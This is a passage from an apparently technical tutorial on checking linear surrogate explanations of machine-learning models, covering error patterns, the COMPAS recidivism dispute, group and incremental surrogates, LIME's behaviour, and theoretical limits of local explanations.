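| 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.06 |

The surrogate has an R² of 0.96, yet it estimates one patient's risk at 104% and another's below zero. Capping the estimates at 0 and 1 would remove these impossible values but leave the larger gaps at −2 and 2. At −2, the surrogate's estimate is nearly double the model's. At 2, the surrogate estimates 77% and the model predicts 88%, so a clinic that treats everyone above 80% would treat the patient if it used the model but not if it used the surrogate.

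The factor also poorly approximates the effect of changing the score. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the model's prediction, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The surrogate adds 0.134 in both cases.

In a plot of gaps against the score, flattening appears as a wave that runs below zero, above, below and above again. A simple bend leaves a single arch, as in the earlier fit to *x*² on the inputs 0, 2 and 4. If several attributes affect the score, plotting the gaps against any one of them blurs the wave. Plotting the gaps against the surrogate's estimate usually shows it more clearly, because the estimate combines all the attributes.

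### Interactions

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An extreme example is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Because *x*₁² is always 1, the covariance of *x*₁ with the prediction is E[*x*₁²*x*₂] = E[*x*₂] = 0. The same holds for *x*₂, so both factors are zero. The surrogate's estimate is always 0, the model's prediction is always 1 or −1, and R² is 0. A reader would conclude that neither attribute matters, although together they determine the output.

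An uneven mix of cases can be more misleading. If *x*₂ is +1 in 90% of cases, the factor for *x*₁ becomes 0.8 and R² rises to 0.64. The surrogate works well for this majority, with gaps of 0.2. For the other 10%, the model's prediction falls as *x*₁ rises, so the factor has the wrong sign and the gaps are 1.8.

Interactions are easy to miss in an ordinary gap plot. With the even mix, the gaps at each value of *x*₁ are +1 and −1, which average zero, so the plot has a wide spread but no trend. The pattern appears when the analyst colours the points by the second attribute. In the earlier model, each year of age adds 0.2 percentage points of risk for non-smokers and 0.6 for smokers. If half the patients smoke at every age and the average age is 50, the surrogate's factor for age is 0.4. At 70 its estimate is 4 points too low for smokers and 4 points too high for non-smokers, and at 30 the errors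 are reversed. Plotted against age, the two groups' gaps form an X that crosses at the average age.

House prices are a less artificial example. When Bo and colleagues fitted separate factors to small and large houses, each bathroom added about $16,000 to the price of houses with less than 2,500 square feet of living area and $57,000 to the price of larger ones. Wang and colleagues give a similar contrast for living area, which added $63,000 per thousand square feet in small houses and $240,000 in large ones. A single factor for bathrooms or living area can match at most one of its two rates.

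### Thresholds

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for every value of an attribute from 1 to 5, and 60% for every value from 6 to 10. With one case at each value, the least-squares factor is 7.6 percentage points per unit and R² is 0.76. But no single step changes the prediction by close to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine steps from 1 to 10 leave it unchanged, and the step from 5 to 6 adds 50 points.

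The gap rises from −9 points at a value of 1 to +21 at 5, drops to −21 at 6, and rises to +9 at 10. Flattening produces a similar wave, but here the drop happens between neighbouring values. Grouping the attribute into wide bins before plotting may average the drop away, so it is better to plot individual cases first. Random forests consist entirely of steps, but they cause this problem only when many trees split at nearly the same value. Otherwise the steps are small and scattered, and a line can follow them reasonably well.

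### Places with few cases

Least squares gives little weight to regions with few cases, so the factors mostly reflect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a pollution model's prediction is 60 micrograms at the average wind speed of 2 metres per second, falls by 10 for each additional metre per second up to 5, and then stays at 30. If winds above 5 are very rare, the factor will be close to −10. At 9 metres per second, the surrogate's estimate is −10 micrograms, 40 below the model's prediction of 30. If one hour in 500 is like this and the predictions have a standard deviation of 30, these hours lower R² by only 0.004.

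In the plot, the gaps stay near zero where the points are dense and move away from zero in the tail, where points are sparse. Marking the 1st and 99th percentiles of each attribute makes the tail easier to see. But a plot against one attribute will not reveal a case whose values are each ordinary but rare in combination, such as a house of 1,200 square feet with five bathrooms.

An isolated case can also pull the line towards itself, which makes its gap deceptively small. In the earlier fit of *x*² to the inputs 0, 1 and 5, the gaps are −1.9, 2.4 and −0.5. The isolated input, 5, has the smallest gap, although the model's slope there is 10 and the factor is 5.3. If the analyst refits without it, the factor drops to 1 and the gap at 5 becomes −20. Refitting without the most extreme cases is a useful check when the table is small.

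### Errors that cancel

A small gap does not guarantee that the contributions are right. If a model has no interactions, its prediction is a constant plus a separate curve *g*<sub>r</sub> for each attribute, and the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_r \Big[\text{factor}_r \times \text{deviation}_r - \big(g_r(x_r) - E[g_r(x_r)]\big)\Big]$$

Each term in the sum is the error in one contribution, and errors with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the average prediction is 20%, which is also the model's prediction for a patient with average values. For an older patient with high blood sugar, the model adds 12 points for age and 2 for blood sugar, while the surrogate adds 7 for each. Both predict 34%, so the gap is zero. A doctor who reads the explanation would expect the predicted risk to fall by 7 points if the patient's blood sugar returned to average, but it would fall by 2.

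The errors will rarely cancel for every patient. If age and blood sugar vary independently, plotting the gaps against each attribute will still show the curves. If the two attributes are strongly correlated, the errors may cancel in nearly every row, as they did in the earlier surrogate with the column *z*. In that case, only rerunning the model on altered inputs will reveal the errors.

### A checking procedure

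The analyst first makes one plot for each attribute and one for the surrogate's estimate, all on cases held out from fitting. A running average makes trends easier to see, but the individual points should stay visible because an average can hide interactions and thresholds. If the spread is wide and the average is flat, the analyst should redraw the plot with the points coloured by each of the other attributes in turn.

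A table of gaps by group comes next. It should show both the average signed gap and the average size of the gap, since a group whose estimates are all 5 points too high has a different problem from one whose gaps go both ways. In Bo and colleagues' house-price example, the global surrogate's mean absolute gap was $68,400 overall, $54,300 for houses under 2,500 square feet and $107,000 for larger ones. The random forest's own error against sale prices was also about twice as large for the bigger houses ($213,200 against $102,900), so the gap was about half the forest's error in both groups.

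A table by decile of the model's prediction (ten equal groups, from lowest to highest) will show a trend in the gaps even if a straight line is the right shape. In a least-squares fit, the surrogate's estimates vary less than the model's predictions, so the gap (estimate minus prediction) falls on average by 1 − R² for each unit that the prediction rises. With an R² of 0.89 and bell-shaped predictions with a standard deviation of 60 micrograms, the surrogate will be about 12 micrograms too low in the top decile, whatever the cause of the gaps. That error matters to people in the top decile, but it is not evidence of a curve. Deciles of the surrogate's estimate do not have this built-in slope, so a pattern across them does suggest that a straight line is the wrong shape.

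The third check concerns cases near a decision threshold. If a clinic acts at 20% and the typical gap is 7 points, the explanation can easily support the opposite decision for patients with predictions between about 13% and 27%. An analyst should list the patients for whom the surrogate and the model fall on different sides of the threshold, and look for attributes they share.

The last check tests the contributions. For a sample of cases, the analyst changes one attribute, reruns the model, and compares the change in its prediction with the factor times the size of the step. With five attributes and a step in each direction, 100 cases require 1,100 runs, including one for each original case. The step should be one that users would ask about, such as five years of age or one bathroom. A tiny step usually doesn't change a random forest's prediction. The analyst should count how often the factor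 has the wrong sign, because an average can hide this. In the example with the uneven mix, the factor for *x*₁ and the model's average slope are both 0.8, but the factor has the wrong sign for one case in ten.

### The COMPAS dispute

Outsiders who cannot run a model cannot do the last check. This was true of the people who tried to explain COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (also called Equivant), computes a raw score from a questionnaire and a criminal record, then converts it to a scale from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

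In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicted whether COMPAS rated a person low (1 to 4) or higher. The attributes were race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three brackets (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The regression was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS on the log-odds scale, though it lacked many of the model's attributes and included later reoffending, which could not have been an input to COMPAS.

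The coefficient was 0.477 for Black defendants compared with white ones, with a standard error of 0.069. It was 1.308 for people under 25 and −1.356 for those over 45, compared with the middle bracket. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for the other attributes. That percentage fits the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later one. His probability of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the same coefficient gives probabilities of 45% and 57%, so the Black defendant is only 26% more likely to get a higher score.

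Northpointe objected that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether race was related to a high score among people similar in age, sex and criminal history, not to predict who would reoffend. It found that race was related to a high score among such people.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) challenged how the regression handled age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, in which age and age at first arrest have negative weights. People who were first arrested at their current age and have the lowest possible values on everything else should therefore have the lowest score for their age. If the formula is linear, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted them and found that the line was bent. The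 general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score's rate of decline changed more, from 0.205 points a year before age 22 to 0.026 after 48.

Using the lowest scores has an advantage over least squares when many attributes are missing. Unknown questionnaire answers affect the average score at each age, but if they can only raise a score, they do not change the lowest ones. The bend does not seem to come from the larger number of young defendants. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), the preprint of the article, reports nearly the same curve from a sample of at most 150 people of each age.

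The method assumes that at most ages, someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every part of the questionnaire, including the parts on work, education and drug use, for which they had no data. They could only partly check this assumption. If hardly any 19-year-olds have a finished education and a year of steady work, the lowest observed scores at that age would be too high, and a straight line could look bent. However, they point out that at many ages several people had exactly the same lowest score, which would be an odd coincidence if unknown answers had raised it.

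Curvature in the effect of age could affect the coefficient for race because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 at assessment against 33 for white defendants. On the reconstructed curve, a 29-year-old scores 0.17 points more than a 32-year-old. ProPublica's regression puts both in the same bracket, so it cannot attribute that difference to age and may attribute part of it to race. The column *z* earlier captured curvature in *x* in the same way. In a plot of gaps against age, the brackets would produce a sawtooth, with gaps that rise within each bracket and drop at its upper edge. The preprint described ProPublica's mistake as assuming a linear effect of age, and the published article corrected this to the three brackets. The argument still holds, because brackets do not follow the curve either.

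Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race lowered the root mean squared error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

These small improvements are weaker evidence than they look. Adding race lowered the linear model's mean squared error by about 0.0125, which is what one would expect if two equally large groups differed by 0.22 points on average. On the reconstructed curve, a defendant under 33 would have to be four years younger to score 0.22 points more. A difference of that size could come from the questions about jobs and schooling rather than from race itself, which does not appear in Northpointe's published formula. When Rudin and colleagues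 reran ProPublica's regression on 5,759 defendants, the coefficient for Black defendants was 0.521, but they kept the age brackets. Replacing the brackets with the curve would test more directly how much of the coefficient is due to age.

ProPublica also found, without using the regression, that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had been scored as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues answer that a rule predicting arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger also produces a gap between the two groups, of about 10 percentage points. Age could therefore explain some of the disparity, but this rule reproduces less than half of it.

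Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin and colleagues quote them in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's formula an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the score may indeed use a curved function of age. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the article had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, a clearer relationship between the score and criminal history began to emerge. This weakens their earlier finding that the score depends little on criminal history, and it means that their comparison with and without race used an imperfect measure of criminal history.

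*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Reoffending is one of the attributes in the regression, so the mistake could affect the other coefficients too.

The evidence that the score depends nonlinearly on age is fairly strong, especially after Northpointe's reply, and is a good reason not to read 0.477 as the weight of race in the formula. It is less clear how large a difference would remain between Black and white defendants of the same age and record, because neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues had the complete questionnaires. Northpointe could settle the question about age by changing only the age in a few hundred records and recomputing the scores.

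## Using different factors for groups and single cases

If a single set of factors fits the model badly, a surrogate can use separate factors for each group or each case. Such a surrogate can follow the model more closely than a global one, but people have more numbers to read, and each number applies to fewer cases.

### Splitting the cases into groups

Bo and colleagues choose the groups with a linear model tree, which works as follows:

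1. Take one attribute and one possible cut-off, such as a living area of 2,000 square feet.
2. Fit a separate linear surrogate to the model's predictions on each side of the cut-off.
3. Add up the squared gaps of the two surrogates.
4. Repeat this for every attribute and every cut-off, and keep the split with the smallest total.

A tree could split each group again, but here it stops after one split. For King County house prices, the best cut-off was 2,500 square feet of living area. About 27% of the houses appear to be that large, based on how the average gaps in the two groups combine.

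Because the tree fits a line in each group rather than an average, it can find useful splits that an ordinary regression tree would miss. In the earlier example of *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with both inputs equal to +1 or −1, the average prediction is 0 whether *x*₂ is +1 or −1. Splitting on *x*₂ alone would therefore not reduce the error of an ordinary regression tree, which predicts one number per group. In a linear model tree, the same split gives *x*₁ a factor of +1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the gaps disappear. A threshold also needs only one cut, at the jump. A smooth curve needs more cuts, but the first one helps a lot. For a parabola with evenly spread inputs, splitting the range in the middle reduces the typical gap to a quarter of its original size.

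The rule uses a single attribute so that people can apply it at a glance. A more flexible way to separate the groups could reduce the gaps further, but it might produce a rule such as "16 times the number of bathrooms plus 120 times the grade is below 697".

With two groups, the designer also has to decide which average to measure from. If a large house's deviations are measured from the average large house, the constant is the model's mean prediction for large houses, and the contributions explain why this house costs more or less than other large houses. Measuring from the average of all houses keeps the deviations the same in both groups. But the constant for large houses is then their formula applied to an average house that is too small to belong to the group, so it is no longer an average. Bo and colleagues avoid the choice by multiplying factors by raw values, but one of their explanations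 then has a constant of about −$1.29 million for large houses.

### Base factors and changes

A group surrogate with four attributes and two groups has ten numbers, including the constants. Bo and colleagues propose an *incremental* surrogate to reduce this. It has *base* factors *w* for the larger, typical group, and the smaller group uses the same factors plus a change Δ:

$$\text{estimate} = \begin{cases} a + \sum_r w_r x_r & \text{in the typical group}\\[2pt] (a + \Delta_0) + \sum_r (w_r + \Delta_r)\,x_r & \text{in the smaller group}\end{cases}$$

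An optimiser chooses all the numbers together to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{cases}} (\text{estimate} - \text{prediction})^2 + \lambda \sum_r |\Delta_r|$$

The second term is an L1 penalty on the changes, which sets small ones to exactly zero. If λ is zero, the result is the group surrogate. If λ is very large, both groups have the same factors.

Only the constant and the factors for living area and age needed to change between small and large houses. Each thousand square feet adds $95,000 in a small house and $95,000 + $120,000 = $215,000 in a large one. Each year of age adds $3,100, plus another $760 in a large house. The factors for bathrooms ($25,000) and grade ($140,000) are the same in both groups, so a reader has eight numbers to learn instead of ten.

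In the group surrogate, a bathroom adds $16,000 in small houses and $57,000 in large ones, but the shared bathroom factor casts some doubt on this contrast. Using one factor for both, along with the other changes that the penalty causes, raises the average gap by only $2,600 for large houses and $6,200 for small ones. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, so living area can account for much of the difference. The contrast is therefore weakly determined, and it is not strong evidence that the model values bathrooms very differently in large houses.

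An incremental surrogate can also jump at the cut-off. When a 40-year-old house reaches 2,500 square feet, the changes add $300,000 for living area and $30,000 for age but subtract $371,000 through the constant. The estimate therefore drops by about $41,000 and returns to its earlier level only at roughly 2,690 square feet. These figures are approximate because the screen rounds the factors. The loss formula does not prevent such jumps, and a group surrogate can have them too. A designer could prevent them by changing only the living-area factor, and only for the space above 2,500 square feet. The explanation would then be "$95,000 per thousand square feet, plus another $120,000 per thousand above 2,500", which is probably easier to remember than a change in the constant.

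### Fitting a surrogate around one case

A local surrogate takes the idea of groups to its limit. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, creates altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, gives each copy a weight *π* that is larger the closer it is to the case, and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{a,\,\mathbf{w}} \sum_i \pi_i \big(f(\mathbf{x}_i) - a - \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}^*)\big)^2$$

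Here **x**\* is the case that the surrogate explains. For the earlier model *f*(*x*) = *x*² with inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a global surrogate has a factor of 4. Its estimate at 3 is 10, which is 1 too high. To explain the case *x* = 3, we can set the weights to 1 at 3, ½ at 2 and 4, and 0 elsewhere. The factor is then 6, the model's true slope at 3. The estimate is 9.5, which is still 0.5 too high because the surrogate is also fitted to the neighbouring cases.

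The average term does not carry over well to local surrogates. When inputs are measured from their overall average of 2, this surrogate's constant is 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, which matches neither the model's average prediction of 6 nor its prediction of 4 at the average input. A local surrogate is better for showing how small changes to this case affect the prediction than for explaining why the prediction is above average.

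Bo and colleagues give an example with real data. The table below shows three explanations of the random forest's price prediction for the same house, which has 1¾ bathrooms, 1,500 square feet, a grade of 6 and an age of 66 years. The predicted price is $336,000. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| | Group | Incremental | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per bathroom | 16 | 25 | −2.2 |
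| Per thousand square feet | 63 | 95 | −18 |
| Per grade | 120 | 140 | −7.1 |
| Per year of age | about 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.19 |
| Constant | −697 | −917 | 396 |
| Estimate | 314 | 296 | 336 |

The local surrogate's estimate is by far the closest to the forest's prediction, within 0.1%. But its factors imply that more bathrooms, more space and better construction all lower the price. The forest's predictions move in steps, so they may really be flat or fall slightly around this house. An owner who used the factors to estimate the price at grade 9 would subtract $21,000 with the local surrogate but add $360,000 with the group surrogate. Most of the local estimate comes from its constant, so the close match is little evidence that the factors are useful.

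### What LIME's default version does to a table

A screen that multiplies a factor by an attribute's value needs LIME with its default binning turned off. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default version for continuous attributes in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. This version first divides each attribute into four bins, each with a quarter of the training data. To create an altered copy of a case, it picks a random bin for each attribute and draws a value from that bin. It then replaces each value with 1 if it is in the same bin as the case's own value and with 0 otherwise, and fits the weighted regression to these ones and zeros.

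The coefficient therefore shows what being in this bin is worth compared with being in another, rather than what one more unit is worth. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that if the model is linear, with many copies and no penalty, the coefficient approaches

$$\text{slope} \times (\text{mean of the case's bin} - \text{average of the other bins' means})$$

Suppose an attribute is spread evenly from 0 to 8 and the model rises by 2 per unit everywhere.

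| Case's bin | Mean of the bin | Average of the other means | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 5 | −8 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 4.33 | −2.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.7 |
| 6 to 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The slope is the same in every row, but the coefficient changes size and sign. The coefficient equals the slope times 4/3 of the difference between the bin's mean and the average of all four means. For a linear model, LIME's default output is therefore a coarse version of a contribution. Anyone who reads it as a factor will wrongly think that the attribute lowers the prediction for half the cases.

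The number of bins also affects the coefficients. With five equal bins, a case in the middle one gets a coefficient of zero however steep the model is. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments on a linear model, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. Cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, but nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary can get very different ones.

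The default version is not very local either. With five attributes and 5,000 copies, only about five copies share all their bins with the case. At the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg analyse, a copy that shares none still has about half the full weight. For a nonlinear model, changing this width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. LIME does give a coefficient of about zero to an attribute that the model ignores, because it draws the attributes independently, so it would avoid the error that column *z* caused in the global surrogate earlier. But drawing them independently also produces some copies with combinations of values that never occur.

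Some versions of LIME switch attributes off by setting them to zero instead of binning them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that for a linear model these versions return each attribute's factor multiplied by its value. They confirmed this on a linear regression predicting life expectancy from 20 attributes of countries. Methods that add small random amounts to the attributes and work directly with the altered values return the factors themselves. For continuous attributes, these are the methods to use if people are meant to calculate with the result.

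### How much the gaps shrink

Bo and colleagues compared the four kinds of surrogate on three tables: the house sales, 1,025 records of people with and without heart disease, and 398 cars with their fuel economy. Each surrogate used four attributes. For heart disease these were age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, and for cars they were number of cylinders, engine displacement, horsepower and weight. The model was a random forest for each table. On held-out cases, its R² was 0.67 for house prices and 0.71 for fuel economy, and it classified 86% of people correctly.

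They split each data table into two groups and used the same cut-off for the group and incremental surrogates, so only the factors differed. The table shows the mean absolute gap in five-fold cross-validation.

| | Global | Incremental | Group | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **House prices ($ thousand)** | 68.4 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 32.4 |
| Under 2,500 square feet | 54.3 | 41.3 | 35.1 | 26.9 |
| 2,500 square feet or more | 107.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 47.0 |
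| **Heart disease (percentage points)** | 18.2 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Under 58 years | 16.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| 58 years or over | 20.0 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 9.4 |
| **Fuel economy (miles per gallon)** | 1.91 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Under 92 horsepower | 2.17 | 1.36 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 92 horsepower or more | 1.69 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

One split reduced the gap by 43% for fuel economy, 29% for house prices and only 15% for heart disease. An analyst can't assume that splitting will help much, but trying it takes little effort. The heart-disease surrogates remained poor even with two groups, because a typical gap of 15 points is too large for explaining an individual's risk.

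The incremental surrogate was almost as faithful as the group surrogate for heart disease and fuel economy, where the differences were smaller than the variation between folds. For house prices, it lost about a quarter of the improvement. Most of this loss was on small houses, because their factors also had to fit large houses.

The smaller group can be the easier one to explain. Cars with at least 92 horsepower formed the smaller group, and every surrogate had smaller gaps for them than for the other cars. The forest's own errors were also smaller for them (1.93 against 3.37 miles per gallon). This may be because powerful cars all use a lot of fuel, so their mileage varies less. Labels such as "typical" and "outlier", which Bo and colleagues use for the two groups, can therefore mislead readers about where an explanation is reliable.

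The low gaps of the local surrogates also call for caution, because each surrogate explains a single case and the average covers thousands of different formulas. A local surrogate with a gap of $32,400 may be useless for the next house, while a global surrogate can be applied to it even though its gap is $68,400.

Bo and colleagues also moved the cut-offs by hand, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each attribute, and refitted the surrogates. The overall gap was lowest at the tree's cut-off. At every cut-off for living area, the changes to the bathroom and grade factors stayed close to zero. The change to the living-area factor was also zero when the cut-off was below 1,800 square feet. A designer who prefers a round number can move the cut-off and check in the same way how much this widens the gap.

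One can also fit the same formulas to the true outcomes and use them instead of the forest. For fuel economy, the two-group linear model had an average error of 2.78 miles per gallon, against 2.65 for the forest, a difference well within the variation between folds. For house prices, the error was $138,100 for the two-group model and $132,500 for the forest. In these two tables, there is a good case for replacing the forest with the two-group model, which needs no separate explanation. That case doesn't hold for heart disease, where the forest classified 85% of people correctly and the two-group model only 71%.

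### Reusing factors for a second prediction

Wang and colleagues extended the incremental surrogate to models that make related predictions. Someone who has learned the factors for PM2.5 may also need to understand predictions of PM10, which includes coarser particles. Instead of a second set of factors, they give a *scale* for each one:

$$\text{factor}_r^{\text{PM10}} = \text{scale}_r \times \text{factor}_r^{\text{PM2.5}}$$

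An optimiser fits both surrogates at once, with a penalty on |scale − 1|, so that most scales are exactly or nearly 1 and people can ignore them. A negative scale means the attribute has opposite effects on the two predictions. For example, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes but lowers the risk of osteoporosis. Because scales have no unit, this penalty does not depend on the units in the table, unlike the penalty on changes. Scaling does not work if an attribute matters only for the second prediction, because its factor for the first is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

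For the hour in Beijing from the first worked example, the two explanations look like this:

| | PM2.5 contribution | Scale | PM10 contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | −2.8 | 1.1 | −3 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 32 | 1.1 | 34 |
| Carbon monoxide | 148 | 1 | 149 |
| Ozone | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| Wind speed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average term | 199 | 1.1 | 228 |
| Surrogate's estimate | 364 | | 395 |
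| Model's prediction | 377 | | 414 |

A reader has to learn three scales instead of six new numbers. Rounding again makes the arithmetic inexact, since 199 × 1.1 is 219, not 228. The estimates for this hour differ by 31 micrograms, and the higher average term accounts for 29 of them. "The same as PM2.5, plus 29" would therefore be a simpler explanation and nearly as good. It would also make physical sense, because PM10 includes all the PM2.5.

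For the two pollutants, the 0.01 loss in R² mentioned earlier makes the typical error about 4% larger. Diabetes and heart disease showed no measurable loss. Linking the two formulas caused a larger loss when Wang and colleagues fitted them to true outcomes instead of a network's predictions. Accuracy then fell from 73.9% to 70.5% for heart disease and from 79.7% to 78.2% for diabetes. Linked factors may therefore be good enough to explain a model but not to replace it.

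They also translate factors between different attributes for the same prediction. If each original attribute's deviation is roughly a weighted sum of the new attributes' deviations, with the weights in a matrix *M*, then substituting this into the surrogate's formula gives

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = M^\top \mathbf{w}_{\text{original}}$$

For a person 170 centimetres tall who weighs 78 kilograms, body mass index is 27. Near those values, it rises by about 0.35 per kilogram and falls by about 0.32 per centimetre. A factor of 1 percentage point of risk per unit of body mass index therefore becomes 0.35 points per kilogram and −0.32 points per centimetre. This translation is good because weight and height determine body mass index. Wang and colleagues also use air pressure and temperature as a pair. Translating between those two relies only on a correlation, so it will be wrong on days when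 they do not move together as usual.

### The limits of local explanations

Han and colleagues proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. It applies to any class of simple surrogates, such as all linear ones. Suppose *d* is the smallest worst-case gap between surrogate and model that any member of the class can achieve over all inputs. Then every surrogate in the class, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has a worst gap of at least *d* in some other neighbourhood.

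The proof relies on the local surrogate being a member of the class, which means its largest gap over all inputs is at least *d*. That gap occurs at some input, so any neighbourhood around that input contains a gap of at least *d*. For *x*² on inputs from 0 to 4, the best line is 4*x* − 2, which is never off by more than 2. The tangent at *x* = 1 is 2*x* − 1, which has no gap there but is 9 too low at *x* = 4.

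The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood might contain no real cases. In practice, the theorem is a reason to state the neighbourhood along with the explanation. Han and colleagues also show that eight popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, amount to fitting a linear function over different neighbourhoods or with different measures of error, which explains why the methods often disagree about the same prediction. In their tests on a neural network, LIME and SHAP were better at finding unimportant attributes when the test replaced attributes with zero, while methods based on slopes were better when it added random noise. A comparison of local methods can therefore favour those that alter the data in the same way as the test.

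Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask the more basic question of whether a local explanation reveals anything that the prediction did not. Knowing a model's class of functions and its prediction for one case still leaves many possible models. An explanation is *informative* if the possible models that also fit the explanation are, as a set, less flexible. Flexibility here means how well the best model in the set can match random labels, which is known as Rademacher complexity.

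By this definition, an explanation needs more than close agreement with the model at the case. A statement that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful there but rules nothing out. The local surrogate for the house above comes close to this, because most of its estimate is in the constant.

The model's slopes at the case are informative only for some classes of models. If the model is known to be linear, its slopes and one prediction determine it completely. If it could be any differentiable function, the slopes are uninformative, because one can bend any function within a tiny region around the case to give it the required slopes there, without changing it elsewhere. Limiting how steep the model can be does not solve this problem unless one also limits how fast its slopes can change.

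Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though they draw on the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. They are informative for trees of limited depth if the measure of flexibility uses enough data points. SHAP values are uninformative even for sums of separate curves built from deep trees, although they give each curve's contribution exactly.

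They conclude that local explanations of complex models give no tangible information unless the developer adds something to them, and they doubt that current methods would satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. Their conclusion seems too strong for local surrogates. Their theorems cover exact slopes at one point, and they expect, but do not prove, similar results for slopes averaged over small neighbourhoods. The theorems also allow for any model in a very large class, and a trained model may be much smoother than the worst model in that class.

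Günther and colleagues also propose a remedy that is more useful in practice. The developer can state a radius around the case and a limit on how fast the slopes change within it. They prove that slopes with this guarantee are informative, provided that the model's steepness is also limited. If the slope changes by at most δ per unit, an estimate based on the slope at the case is off by at most ½δ*s*² at a distance of *s*. For example, suppose a patient's risk rises by 0.5 percentage points per year of age, and this rate changes by at most 0.02 per year. The estimate for the same patient ten years older is then within 1 percentage point of the model's prediction.

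Few developers of neural networks could prove such a limit. The analyst can instead run the model on a few thousand altered copies within a stated range and report how large the gaps are. This can miss a narrow spike between the copies, but a spike that thousands of copies miss will rarely affect a real case.

### Local surrogates that bend

Recent work tries to make local surrogates more faithful by dropping the straight line. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, propose a method called HF-LIME, which builds the surrogate from *hinge functions*. A hinge function is zero on one side of a chosen value and rises in a straight line on the other. A constant and a single hinge exactly reproduce the earlier pollution model, which levels off at 30 micrograms once the wind reaches 5 metres per second:

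$$30 + 10 \times \max(0,\; 5 - \text{wind speed})$$

HF-LIME also draws its altered copies directly from a ball around the case, instead of drawing them widely and giving the distant ones less weight. An earlier method, LEMON, samples the same way but uses a linear surrogate, so comparing the two shows the effect of the bends. Shrestha and colleagues tested all three methods on five tables with three kinds of classifier. The results below give the root mean squared gap for diabetes, in percentage points. A larger width means a larger neighbourhood, and 2.25 is LIME's default for this table.

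| Width | Random forest: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Neural network: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 2.25 | 24.7 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 24.2 | 14.5 | 13.9 |

On average, HF-LIME's gaps were 65% smaller than LIME's and 32% smaller than LEMON's. The comparison with LEMON is more meaningful, because in some tests LIME did worse than no explanation would. On a table of wines, LIME's gap reached 85 points, while a surrogate that always predicted 50% could be off by at most 50. Much of LIME's disadvantage therefore comes from where it draws its copies.

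The bends helped at every width for the random forest, but for the neural network they made a clear difference only in small neighbourhoods, where the linear surrogate's gap was already at most about 3 points. At LIME's default width, both surrogates were off by about 14 points.

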